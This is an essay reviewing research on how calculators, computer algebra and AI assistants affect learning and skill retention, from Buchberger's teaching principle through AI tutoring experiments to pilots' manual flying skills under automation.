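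Buchberger calls a problem "trivialized" once mathematicians have found an algorithm that solves it, and his examples include sorting and linear equations. He thinks it unreasonable to keep solving such problems by hand. People seldom mention that he makes an exception to his rule for students of applied subjects such as architecture and biology, with whom teachers may be populists.

Park (2006), in *Recommended learning exercises for beginners?*, reduces Buchberger's principle to proving a theorem and then using it. That is fair for a single topic, but Buchberger also applies the principle recursively. A topic that students have finished becomes a tool for learning the next one, so teachers can use the principle to decide which software to allow at each stage.

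### From one equation to two curves

A pupil might begin with 5x − 6 = 2x + 15. She subtracts 2x from both sides to get 3x − 6 = 15, adds 6 to get 3x = 21, and divides by 3 to get x = 7. During this white-box phase she chooses and carries out every step herself.

Next she learns to solve two equations together, such as

2x + 3y = 4
3x − 4y = 5.

The new skill is combining the two equations so that one unknown disappears. Multiplying the first equation by four gives 8x + 12y = 16, and multiplying the second by three gives 9x − 12y = 15. Adding the results eliminates y and leaves 17x = 31. The student already knows how to solve an equation with one unknown, so she can leave the rest to the software, which gives x = 31/17 and then y = 2/17.

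Later, solving pairs of linear equations becomes a tool too. In his lecture, Buchberger looks for a point where the circle x² + y² = 9 crosses the ellipse (x − 1)² + 2y² = 9. He guesses (2.4, 2) from a graph. At that point, the left side of the circle's equation is too large by 0.76 and the left side of the ellipse's by 0.96.

Newton's method improves the guess by treating the curves as if they were straight nearby. If x changes by a small amount h and y by a small amount k, the two left sides change by about 4.8h + 4k and 2.8h + 8k. (The coefficients come from differentiating.) To cancel the errors, the student needs

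4.8h + 4k = −0.76
2.8h + 8k = −0.96.

The software solves this pair and gives h ≈ −0.082 and k ≈ −0.091, so the new guess is about (2.318, 1.909). The errors fall to 0.015 and 0.023, then to below 0.00002 after another round.

| Topic | What the student does | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| One linear equation | Every step | Nothing |
| Two linear equations | Combines them to remove an unknown | Solves the equation that is left |
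| Two curves | Sets up the linear equations and repeats the method | Differentiates, and solves each pair of linear equations |

Buchberger says that solving the linear equations by hand at this stage would teach the student nothing. Newton's method also becomes boring after a few rounds, and he says she should then program it and leave it to the computer, which he calls the "Oberidiot" (chief idiot).

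### Is the hand method worth the time?

Students often learn a different method by hand from the one software uses. A student can find the determinant of a 3-by-3 matrix by adding and subtracting six products. A 10-by-10 matrix would need 3,628,800 products, so software normally simplifies the matrix row by row first, which takes only a few hundred multiplications. For integrals, according to Maxima's *Symbolic Integration*, all the major systems still follow a three-stage design from Joel Moses's thesis, which he summarized in 1971. In *Learning Calculus Through Mathematica*, Eisenberg (2010) therefore questions whether calculus courses should keep teaching integration techniques in the usual way.

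This objection would be serious if the white-box phase were meant to explain the software. But Corless, in *Teaching Mathematics in a Mechanized Environment*, justifies the phase on the grounds that people have to do a certain amount themselves to absorb a concept. A student can learn what a determinant is by working out a small one, whatever method her software uses. If the phase is meant to help students absorb concepts, though, a few small examples may be enough.

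Long practice by hand also takes time from other topics. Corless would stop teaching students to solve differential equations with power series, to make room for numerical methods and training in how to use them. Eisenberg, after 45 years of teaching, says most calculus students are so busy trying to get the symbols right that they have little idea why they are manipulating them. If the numbers are convenient, he would let them work out by hand the quickest route for a lifeguard who runs along a beach and then swims. The same kind of problem with realistic speeds for light passing from air into water leads to a fourth-degree equation, which he would leave to the computer.

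The mathematician Andrzej Kozlowski, who was arguing with Eisenberg, believes that people develop intuition only by doing algebra by hand or in their heads. He worries that lazier students will never understand the basic ideas if they first see that a computer can do everything. But he also thinks students need to do many things by hand only once, so he and Eisenberg disagree more about when students should practice than about how much.

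Zeilberger (2005), in *My Two Favorite Pedagogical Principles by Two of my Favorite Mathematicians*, would replace much of the hand practice with programming, because he thinks students absorb an algorithm much better by programming it than by doing many complicated examples by rote. He taught a class Buchberger's algorithm, which turns a set of equations into an equivalent set that is easier to solve. The students began by hand with x + y = 0 and x² + y² = 0. Since x = −y, the second equation becomes 2y² = 0, and the simpler set is x + y = 0 and y² = 0. They did a harder example by hand and then repeated it one step at a time in Maple, which Zeilberger calls the "gray box" stage. He then encouraged them to program the algorithm themselves, and from then on they could use Maple's built-in command.

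Buchberger's rule is hardest on students who never master the first topic. Kutzler, in *The Algebraic Calculator as a Pedagogical Tool for Teaching Mathematics*, describes a pupil who reaches 3x = 21, tries to get rid of the 3 by subtracting it, and writes x = 18. She chose the wrong step and carried it out wrongly, and the second mistake hides the first. If she tells an algebraic calculator to subtract 3 from both sides, it shows 3x − 3 = 18, and she can see that the step didn't help.

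Kutzler would have the pupil practice simplifying first, then learn to choose the steps while the calculator simplifies, and finally do both without it. The pupil ends up with the same skills Buchberger wants, but can use the calculator to simplify before mastering simplification. Kutzler argues that schools can't wait for every pupil to finish one topic before starting the next. Corless, who generally supports Buchberger's rule, also thinks it sometimes helps to use a tool as a black box for a while and learn how it works later.

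Maasz, in *Black Boxes and Teaching Mathematics*, doubts that the white-box phase has a lasting effect. Pupils may understand why an algorithm works when they learn it, but they later forget the reasons and just put in numbers and get a result. By then the algorithm is a black box even if they carry it out on paper. Maasz sees calculators and computers as simply a new type of black box, which teachers should use if the results are good.

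He would also teach pupils to investigate black boxes from the outside. Suppose a program turns 1, 2, 3 and 4 into 3, 6, 11 and 18. The outputs go up by 3, 5 and 7, and those steps grow by 2 each time, which is the pattern of a quadratic formula. The formula n² + 2 fits, and it predicts 27 for an input of 5. The pupil can test that prediction, but no number of tests would prove the formula.

### Calculus with the software first

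Heid (1988), in *Resequencing Skills and Concepts in Applied Calculus*, reversed the usual order in two college classes with 39 students in total. The students studied the concepts of calculus for 12 weeks while software did the routine manipulation, then practiced the hand techniques only in the last three weeks. Another class of 100 students practiced these techniques for all 15 weeks.

Heid's students understood the concepts better than the other class and did almost as well on a final exam in routine skills, though they had spent only a fifth as much time learning those skills. Murphy adds in *Computer Algebra Systems in Calculus Reform* that the other class's instructor wrote the exam and that the difference in scores was not statistically significant.

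The experiment doesn't show that the order was responsible. Heid designed and taught the new course herself, and her classes were much smaller. Her students also spent most of the term on concepts, which could explain why they understood the concepts better. To test the order, she would have needed another group that spent the first three weeks on hand techniques and the next 12 on concepts with software. Rittle-Johnson and colleagues found no such comparison in their review.

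Ed Dubinsky and Keith Schwingendorf got a similar result at Purdue University. According to Murphy, they left hand techniques to the last two weeks of the first semester, and their students averaged 75% on the department's exam in those techniques, compared with 69% for the whole department. In the second semester they cut the preparation to one week, and their students' scores were almost exactly the same as the department's. Both teams found that a short period of hand practice was enough to pass a conventional exam, but neither showed that students could do without it.

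Jeanette Palmiter's 1986 dissertation compared a traditional integral calculus course with one that used the computer algebra system MACSYMA. Murphy reports that Palmiter tested the MACSYMA students after five weeks and the traditional class after ten. The MACSYMA students did significantly better on the conceptual problems, which they answered without a computer. They also did better on the computational problems, but they used a computer for those.

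The conceptual result is impressive, given that the MACSYMA students had half as long to learn. But the traditional class had to remember its first lessons for twice as long, which may have lowered its scores. The computational result shows that students with software can solve more integrals than students without it, but it can't show whether the MACSYMA students could have integrated by hand.

Other studies suggest that the teaching matters more than having a computer. Cooley (1997), in *Evaluating Student Understanding in a Calculus Course*, gave two classes the same materials and added Mathematica to one of them. The Mathematica class understood certain key topics better. At Ohio State University, Donald Porzio found that students in a course built around Mathematica were better at connecting graphs with formulas than students in a traditional class, but that students with graphing calculators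 were not. Pierce, Herbert and Giri, in *CAS*, describe undergraduates who could use computer algebra for every lesson and assessment but did not take advantage of it. The researchers conclude that teachers have to demonstrate its value and reward students for using it well.

Nearly all these students had learned algebra at school before they began calculus, so the studies provide evidence about delaying the techniques of calculus but little evidence about whether a child could skip algebra. Cheryl Hawker's 1986 study of business calculus, which Murphy also describes, comes closest to testing that. The students who used software had scored significantly lower than the others on an algebra test at the start, but the two groups did about equally well in calculus. Murphy suggests that the software made up for their weak algebra. If so, they needed less algebra than a traditional course assumes,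 though they already knew some.

### Tests with and without a calculator

Researchers have studied calculators far more than computer algebra. *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (Ellington, 2000) combined 53 studies and found that the results depended on whether pupils could use a calculator in the test.

| Pupils taught with calculators | Operational skills, calculator allowed in the test | Operational skills, no calculator in the test |
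|---|---|---|
| Low ability, all grades | Improved | Improved |
| Average ability, high school | Improved | Improved |
| Average ability, kindergarten to grade 8 | Improved | No difference |
| High ability, all grades | Improved | No difference |

Problem-solving skills improved whether or not pupils had a calculator in the test. When they had one, the improvement may have come only from the calculator doing the arithmetic. The last column is better evidence of what pupils learned, and it shows no sign that calculators harmed any group's skills on paper.

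But the studies added calculators to traditional lessons, so most pupils were presumably still learning arithmetic by hand. Ellington also found too little data to say whether pupils kept their skills later or could apply them to new kinds of problems. These results therefore give little support for replacing hand arithmetic with calculators.

An earlier review of 34 studies, *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*, likewise found that calculators helped with computation, especially when pupils could use them in the test. It found very little evidence that they improve understanding of concepts. Researchers who reported such improvements in calculus had usually redesigned the whole course.

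Opponents of calculators sometimes cite the US National Mathematics Advisory Panel. The Hechinger Report quotes the panel's 2008 warning that calculators will harm fluency "to the degree that calculators impede the development of automaticity", the ability to calculate without thinking about each step. The warning is almost true by definition, and it does not show whether calculators do impede automaticity.

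Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment with third graders that tested this more directly. Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz had some children work out multiplication problems themselves for one class period, while others read the answers from a calculator. All the children used a calculator to check their answers. The researchers then tested them on other multiplication problems.

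Children who knew few multiplication facts did worse on the test if they had practiced with the calculator. For children who already knew some, the kind of practice made no difference. The calculator groups had done more problems with fewer errors, so the weaker children learned less even though they saw more correct answers. This fits Buchberger's rule well, because the calculator did harm only while the topic was new. But one period of practice with multiplication facts, which children have to memorize, may be weak evidence about algebra.

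A 2008 meta-analysis by Tokpah found that computer algebra had an average benefit of 0.38 standard deviations across 102 comparisons, which would move an average student to about the 65th percentile. Large experiments with digital tools in ninth-grade algebra, published in 2007 and 2009, found no reliable effect. *Advancing Conceptual Understanding*, a newer synthesis, covers 88 studies from 1990 to 2025, but it combines computer algebra with games, augmented reality and several other technologies, so its overall average can't show whether a teacher should begin with hand methods.

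### How much to do by hand

There is better evidence that students need to practice by hand than that they need to do so before using software. The third graders who knew few multiplication facts needed to produce answers themselves. Heid's students did practice calculus techniques by hand, but later and for much less time than usual. A teacher can therefore introduce derivatives with software before her students can work them out by hand, but she shouldn't expect them to learn the hand technique by watching the software.

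Fifteen weeks of practice seems far more than most students need if three weeks gets them almost as far. Nobody knows how little would be enough, or whether students remember techniques as well after a short course. Working a few simple examples by hand before using software is a reasonable policy for calculus, but it is riskier for school algebra. Kutzler reports that the technology made teaching more efficient in trials in Austria and elsewhere when teachers used it "properly", but he gives no figures, and a failed class could be blamed on improper use rather than on the method.

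These experiments don't show whether hand practice helps students notice wrong answers, because none of them gave students false output from computer algebra, the way the experiments with faulty calculators did for arithmetic. A test of this might use something like an exam question that Corless found at his own university. It asks for the area under 1/(x(2x + 1)) from x = 1 to infinity and offers five answers: infinity, ln(1/3), ln(2/3), ln 3 and 3 ln 3.

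All five are wrong. The function is always positive in this range, so the area can't be ln(1/3) or ln(2/3), which are negative. The function is also smaller than 1/(2x²), and the area under that curve from 1 to infinity is ½. The answer is therefore between 0 and ½, which rules out the other three. Maple gives ln(3/2), or about 0.41.

To reject the five answers, a student needs to integrate only 1/x², one of the first examples in any course. She doesn't need the usual hand technique of splitting the original function into two simpler ones. That technique can mislead her here, because the areas under both simpler functions are infinite. Corless notes that some students will subtract infinity from infinity, call the result zero and reach the right answer by luck.

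Teachers can have students practice this kind of reasoning in classes that use software. *Computer Algebra in Education* suggests asking students how they know that an integral exists, what problem it might answer and roughly how large it should be. Corless shows a result from the website Wolfram Alpha and asks whether it is correct. One of his students complained about technology because "now I have to think about what the answer means!"

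Experience with a method can also help when the software fails. In Buchberger's lecture, Mathematica's Solve command can't solve a pair of equations containing sines, so he plots the curves, zooms in on a crossing and reads off the point (2.9, 2.96). Starting from that point, a numerical command quickly finds the solution near (2.871, 2.964). A student who has worked through Newton's method knows that it needs a good first guess and can look for one on a graph. An architect could learn to do this from the manual, with little need to do the iterations by hand. Buchberger's exception for applied subjects would cover her, and perhaps also the students in Heid's applied calculus course and Hawker's business course. Their success with less hand work is therefore weak evidence against his rule for future mathematicians, who may have to invent a method when the software has none.

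## Learning a skill while AI does part of the work

A teacher who judged the third graders' multiplication lesson by their worksheets would have favored using the calculator, although the weaker children learned less with it. AI makes it easier to mistake good work for learning, because learners can now hand in good essays or working programs that they couldn't have written themselves.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates two quantities that people often confuse. One is the quality of what someone produces with the tool. The other is the change in what she can do without it,

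ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is her unassisted performance before a period of using the tool and K₁ is her unassisted performance afterwards. Suppose a student scores 40% on her own, hands in programs worth 90% with AI's help, and then scores 45% on her own. Her ΔK is 5 percentage points. If a similar student without AI goes from 40% to 60%, AI has cost her 15 points of learning. Most experiments on AI and learning make this kind of comparison, so a lower score in the AI group usually means slower learning and not deskilling.

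Fan uses an older finding in psychology to explain why easy practice may teach less. Recalling information, keeping track of one's own work and correcting errors all make practice feel harder, but they often make learning last longer. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties". When an AI assistant does this work, the learner may learn less.

Not every difficulty is desirable, though. Fan describes a semester-long trial with 329 students in which some got only reflective questions as feedback and others got the questions plus direct advice. In the first group, 12.1% revised their work, compared with 27.5% in the second. A beginner who doesn't know what to do next may learn little from struggling alone.

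### Learning a new library with GPT-4o

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI gets in the way when programmers learn something new on the job. They recruited 52 people who used Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. This short function, for example, announces each passing second while other functions run:

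```
async def clock():
    while True:
        await trio.sleep(1)
        print("One second has passed")
```

`await` pauses the function while Trio runs others. If a beginner leaves it out, the message prints over and over, no other function runs, and Python prints a warning that something "was never awaited". To fix the problem, she has to find out what `await` does. If an assistant writes the line correctly for her, she has no reason to think about `await`.

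The participants had up to 35 minutes to write two programs, a timer like this one and a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write both programs in full if they asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz on Trio without AI. They had to find bugs, read code and explain concepts, but not write code, since an AI or a web search can easily fix mistakes in syntax.

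The people who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. If AI made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance in about one experiment in a hundred. The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading questions.

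AI didn't save a significant amount of time either. Everyone who had it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second. But some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, the AI group had been much faster, partly because the others got stuck on Python syntax unrelated to Trio. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main experiment, and the advantage shrank.

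Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because it had to deal with more errors. The median participant in that group ran into three, compared with one in the AI group, and many of the extra errors, such as a missing `await`, involved ideas specific to Trio. This would explain why the gap was widest in debugging. The explanation is only plausible, because the experiment randomized access to AI and not the number of errors, and Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question.

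### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people with AI into six patterns.

| What the person did | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest of the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking AI to fix or check the code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
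| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

Like the first group, the last group began by having the assistant write the program, but its members then used the assistant to make sure they understood the code. The kind of effort also seems to matter, since people who typed out the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as those who pasted it.

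The table is weak evidence for which pattern to adopt, because the participants chose the patterns themselves and the highest score is an average of only two people. A programmer who already understands concurrency can ask better questions about Trio, and would probably do better on the quiz however she used the assistant. The people who kept asking AI to fix their code may have done so because they were lost, in which case the poor understanding behind their 24% score was partly a cause of the pattern.

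The comparison between the groups with and without AI doesn't have this problem, because participants were assigned at random. But the experiment was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, which may have encouraged them to hand the work to the AI. GPT-4o is also an old model now. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents require less from the user. That seems likely for people who only want a finished program, although a newer model may explain Trio better to someone who asks.

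### A plain chatbot and a guided one

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, randomly assigned whether nearly 1,000 high school students in Turkey got AI help, and what kind. According to Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, each of the four 90-minute sessions began with a teacher explaining a topic. The students then practiced and took an exam on similar problems without books, notes or laptops. Both the practice and the exam counted toward their grades.

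One group practiced with a textbook and notes. Another used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the textbook group. These percentages are relative, so a student who would have scored 60 with the textbook would score about 50. The GPT Tutor students had solved far more practice problems than the textbook group, but their exam scores were about the same, with no detectable improvement.

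Most students with GPT Base just asked for the answer, which according to Dolan was right only 51% of the time. GPT Tutor had the correct solutions in its instructions, so the two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the harm came from copying answers and how much came from the answers being wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which should remove the harm from wrong answers but not the harm from copying.

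Students with GPT Base mistakenly thought they had learned as much as the others, and those with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam. Students who think they are learning have no reason to change how they use the chatbot. Shen and Tamkin's programmers judged their learning more accurately. The AI group reported learning less, and some of them wrote that they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding.

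### Giving up on fractions

An assistant can do harm even when its answers are right. In three experiments, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave adults recruited online a series of problems in fractions or reading comprehension. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with each fraction problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. A harder problem looked like this:

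(5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10) = 7/12 × 7/10 = 49/120.

Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone faced three more problems alone. They could skip any of them.

| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
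| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass this test by copying from GPT-5. They fixed this in the second experiment by testing everyone before the assistant appeared. The gap in solved problems shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

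The participants had learned fractions before, and ten minutes of help can't have made them forget. The group without AI had just worked through 11 problems, seeing the right answer whenever they made a mistake, and many in the AI group had missed that practice. Those in the AI group may also have been annoyed at having to work after getting used to instant answers. Pay didn't depend on the number of correct answers, so they had little reason not to skip problems. The results are better evidence of missed practice and reduced motivation than of lost ability.

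In the second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had one. Both had worked through the problems unaided, so the difference probably comes from the kind of people who choose not to use an assistant, even though the groups had done about equally well on the easy problems at the start. A similar difference could explain why people who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

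### Students who learned more with AI

AI helped students in a 2025 experiment at Middlebury College. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use AI, and about 70% of those did. All the students then took a test, and a week later they returned for another test and another essay, all without AI.

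Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test than students without it, who averaged 56.3%. The gain was 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 61st percentile. Contractor and Reyes estimate that about a fifth of it came from cheating, since students in the AI group broke the test's rules more often. A week later, when nobody broke the rules, the AI group was ahead by 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though chance could more easily explain this difference.

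A research assistant read the chat logs and sorted the students who used ChatGPT into those who had worked with it, those who had it do the work for them, and those who had done both. The figures show how many standard deviations each group was above or below the students without AI.

| How students used ChatGPT | Students | Essay written with AI | Essay a week later | Test a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
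| It worked with them, mainly by explaining | 46 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.24 |
| Both | 20 | +0.89 | +0.25 | +0.28 |
| It did the work for them, mainly by writing | 7 | +1.50 | −0.14 | −0.24 |

A teacher who saw only the first essays would have thought the seven students who delegated were the best in the class. They had scored higher than the others on a short test before they started, so they weren't simply weak students avoiding the work. But there were only seven of them, they had chosen to delegate, and their low score on the later test could easily be chance. The sharp drop in the quality of their essays is a more reliable result.

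One likely reason AI helped these students but held back Shen and Tamkin's programmers is that it took over a different part of the job. The tests at Middlebury were about the topic, and students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching. The programmers were learning to make Trio work, which was the part the assistant took over. Heid's calculus course had divided the work more like the Middlebury students did.

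Time may be another reason. The Middlebury students had little else to do in the lab, so both groups studied for about the same amount of time. At home, a student who finishes early can stop. Contractor and Reyes describe a study of Chinese secondary students in which AI lowered exam scores mainly among those who finished their homework fastest. AI users who took as long as other students scored the same as them. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 3.2 million interactions on a learning platform. According to Fan, after ChatGPT appeared, students spent less time on the problems it could easily solve, and they did worse on later supervised tests and better on unsupervised ones.

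Other trials support the positive result. Contractor and Reyes collected 14 that gave students AI and later tested them without it, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. The estimates ranged from a loss of 0.19 with Bastani and colleagues' plain chatbot to a gain of 0.86 among engineering students who followed a structured set of prompts. The average excludes trials with professionals and the general public, so it doesn't include Shen and Tamkin or Liu and colleagues. It may also be too high if researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results. Fan says one review of AI in mathematics teaching found this bias to be substantial.

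In *StudentBench* (2026), an AI designed to teach produced gains equivalent to those from human tutoring, a demanding standard. Students took two tests based on the GRE, an exam for admission to graduate school. Between the tests, they spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor or without tutoring. The tutors knew which questions each student had got wrong on the first test but couldn't see the second.

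Teachers can also sometimes influence how students use an ordinary chatbot. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that gave learners the same AI and steered a random subset toward using it as a tutor. This steering raised later test scores in four of the experiments, including one that only required students to take notes. In one of the other two, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but didn't improve their exam results.

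These experiments are the best reason to think that the pattern in the chat logs is not due only to self-selection. Fan describes another experiment, in which 968 people practiced responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations. The AI never did the task for them, so they got full practice as well as feedback.

### Working alone before asking

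If learning depends on effort, a larger penalty for using help should increase learning, because people will try harder before they ask. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 people and puzzles that involved ordering six objects from five clues. For 20 minutes, two groups could press a button that revealed the correct place of one object, while a third group had no help. A solved puzzle was worth one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other. Everyone solved puzzles alone before and after.

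The group with cheap help pressed the button an average of 6.67 times, and the group with expensive help 3.33 times. With practice, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 without help, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order is what we would expect if help reduces learning, but the evidence is weak because the difference between cheap help and none is significant only under a lenient statistical test. The groups were equally accurate at the end. The clearest difference was in speed. The cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, and the group without help took about 92.

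Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time on each puzzle people spent working before they first asked for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more, and once the analysis took this into account, the number of requests made no detectable difference. That agrees well with the results for programmers who had AI write their code and then studied it, but here too people chose how long to try before asking. The "AI" was only a button that revealed part of the answer and couldn't explain anything, so people couldn't learn from it as the Middlebury students did from ChatGPT.

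Over several years, AI may affect strong and weak learners differently. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Yao couldn't see who used AI and looked for possible signs of it, such as more problems solved on the first attempt and fewer quick corrections.

Among users not on the entry lists of two elite contests that ban AI, those with stronger traces of AI use in their practice improved more slowly. An increase of one standard deviation in these traces was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, a difference equal to about 6% of the average gain. Among users on the lists, there was no reliable difference. Among recent newcomers to Codeforces who reached the university contest, those whose practice had shifted further toward this pattern tended to be on higher-scoring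 teams.

Yao suggests that the successful contestants used AI to support their practice, while many others used it to replace practice. This is possible, but a careful programmer who tests her code before submitting it would leave similar traces without any AI. The change in practice habits also doesn't closely match the release date of either Copilot or ChatGPT. The study can't establish that AI slowed anyone down, and even if it did, a 6% effect would be modest.

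An experiment with patent lawyers, which Yao also describes, gives stronger evidence that experience matters. The lawyers drafted documents with or without AI for three months and then did a task without it. Senior lawyers who had used AI did better than those who hadn't. Junior lawyers who had used AI did no better on average, but they had more good scores and more poor ones. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the tasks that others would have learned from.

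### What nobody has measured

These experiments randomized access to AI, its price or the way it responded, but not how much people thought, which seems hard to do. A teacher can assign a chatbot that gives only hints, but a student can still click through them without reading. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) therefore warns that the results don't show that engagement makes the difference, or that any loss lasts.

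Most of the experiments tested people within minutes. The Middlebury students came back after a week, and Fan cites a 120-person trial that gave a surprise test after 45 days. In that trial, people who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. No experiment described here has followed beginners for the years it takes to become a competent programmer or mathematician, and none has tested what happens when they learn from the start with agents that can do nearly all of the work.

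It is also unclear how well a test taken without AI predicts what a learner will need. A programmer who studied Trio with AI will usually have AI when she uses Trio at work. She may need to notice when an agent's program is wrong, and Shen and Tamkin chose questions about debugging and reading code with this in mind. But nobody has given the same flawed program from an agent to people who learned with AI and people who learned without it, and counted who caught the errors. The group that learned without AI did best on debugging, so it would probably catch more errors, unless finding them depended on knowing what the program is for.

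AI companies have records of what millions of people asked their products to do, but Fan points out that these records don't show what those people could later do alone. Fan proposes asking users for permission to link their records to independent tests, and randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their own attempts.

It may be hard to keep a comparison group off AI for months. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did so anyway during a single session. After the researchers gave stricter warnings, about a quarter still did.

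## How skills fade when a tool takes over, and who has to keep them

The programmers who let an assistant write their Trio code had no skill with Trio to lose. An airline pilot already knows how to fly, but she may forget how because the autopilot does it for her.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why a loss of skill can matter most in the systems that seem to need people least. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, such as chemical works, where a computer controls the process and a human operator stands by.

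### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge argues that a designer who considers people unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks that can't be automated. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over if it fails.

Taking over from an automated system requires skill, and skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting smoothly in a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and then overcorrects. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. She will also find it hard to tell whether a fault in the plant or her own misjudged action caused an odd reading.

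An operator's knowledge of the plant also fades, because people most easily remember what they use often. Bainbridge thought that operators learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results, so lectures can't replace practice. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find out.

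The automatic system hands over control when something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual. Suppose a plant has 100 disturbances a year and 95 of them are easy. An operator who handles all 100 gets constant practice. If a computer handles the 95 easy ones, she gets a hard one about every ten weeks. If a better computer handles 99, she gets one a year, probably the worst. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on operator training.

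She was also concerned that the next generation of operators would never have learned to run a plant by hand. Many of the people watching automated plants in 1983 had once done so, and the new systems were "riding on their skills".

The argument applies only if a person has to take over. Bainbridge would let a plant shut itself down if it could do so simply and cheaply. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that unfold within seconds, and she thought nobody should build the plant if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable. An aircraft is a harder case because it can't stop in midair and its crew may have a few minutes to save it.

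### Sixteen pilots without their computers

Some of a pilot's skills fade faster than others. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly by instruments, then retested them after four months without flying. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

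Airline pilots keep flying, but computers do much of the work. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Each had a copilot who carried out routine requests but had been told not to point out problems.

The pilots flew parts of a route with the autopilot on and then by hand. In the most demanding version, they also flew without the flight director, a display that shows which control movements to make. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced this way, but the group still did well. As they approached the airport area, the pilots strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed the assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on 5 of 48. With the autopilot on, the figures were 0 and 1, and the differences could have been due to chance.

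Partial automation sometimes caused more trouble than no automation. When the pilots had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 speed targets if they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only 2 with both off.

Casner and colleagues then took away the flight management computer, which stores the route and directs the aircraft's turns. The pilots had to navigate with charts and radio beacons, which they had all learned to do early in their training.

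| Task without the flight management computer | Significant errors |
|---|---|
| Tuning in a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Flying to the beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Keeping to assigned speeds | 0 of 32 |
| Keeping to assigned altitudes | 5 of 32 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Identifying the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Staying above the minimum altitude | 3 of 16 |
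| Flying the right heading after abandoning the landing | 6 of 16 |

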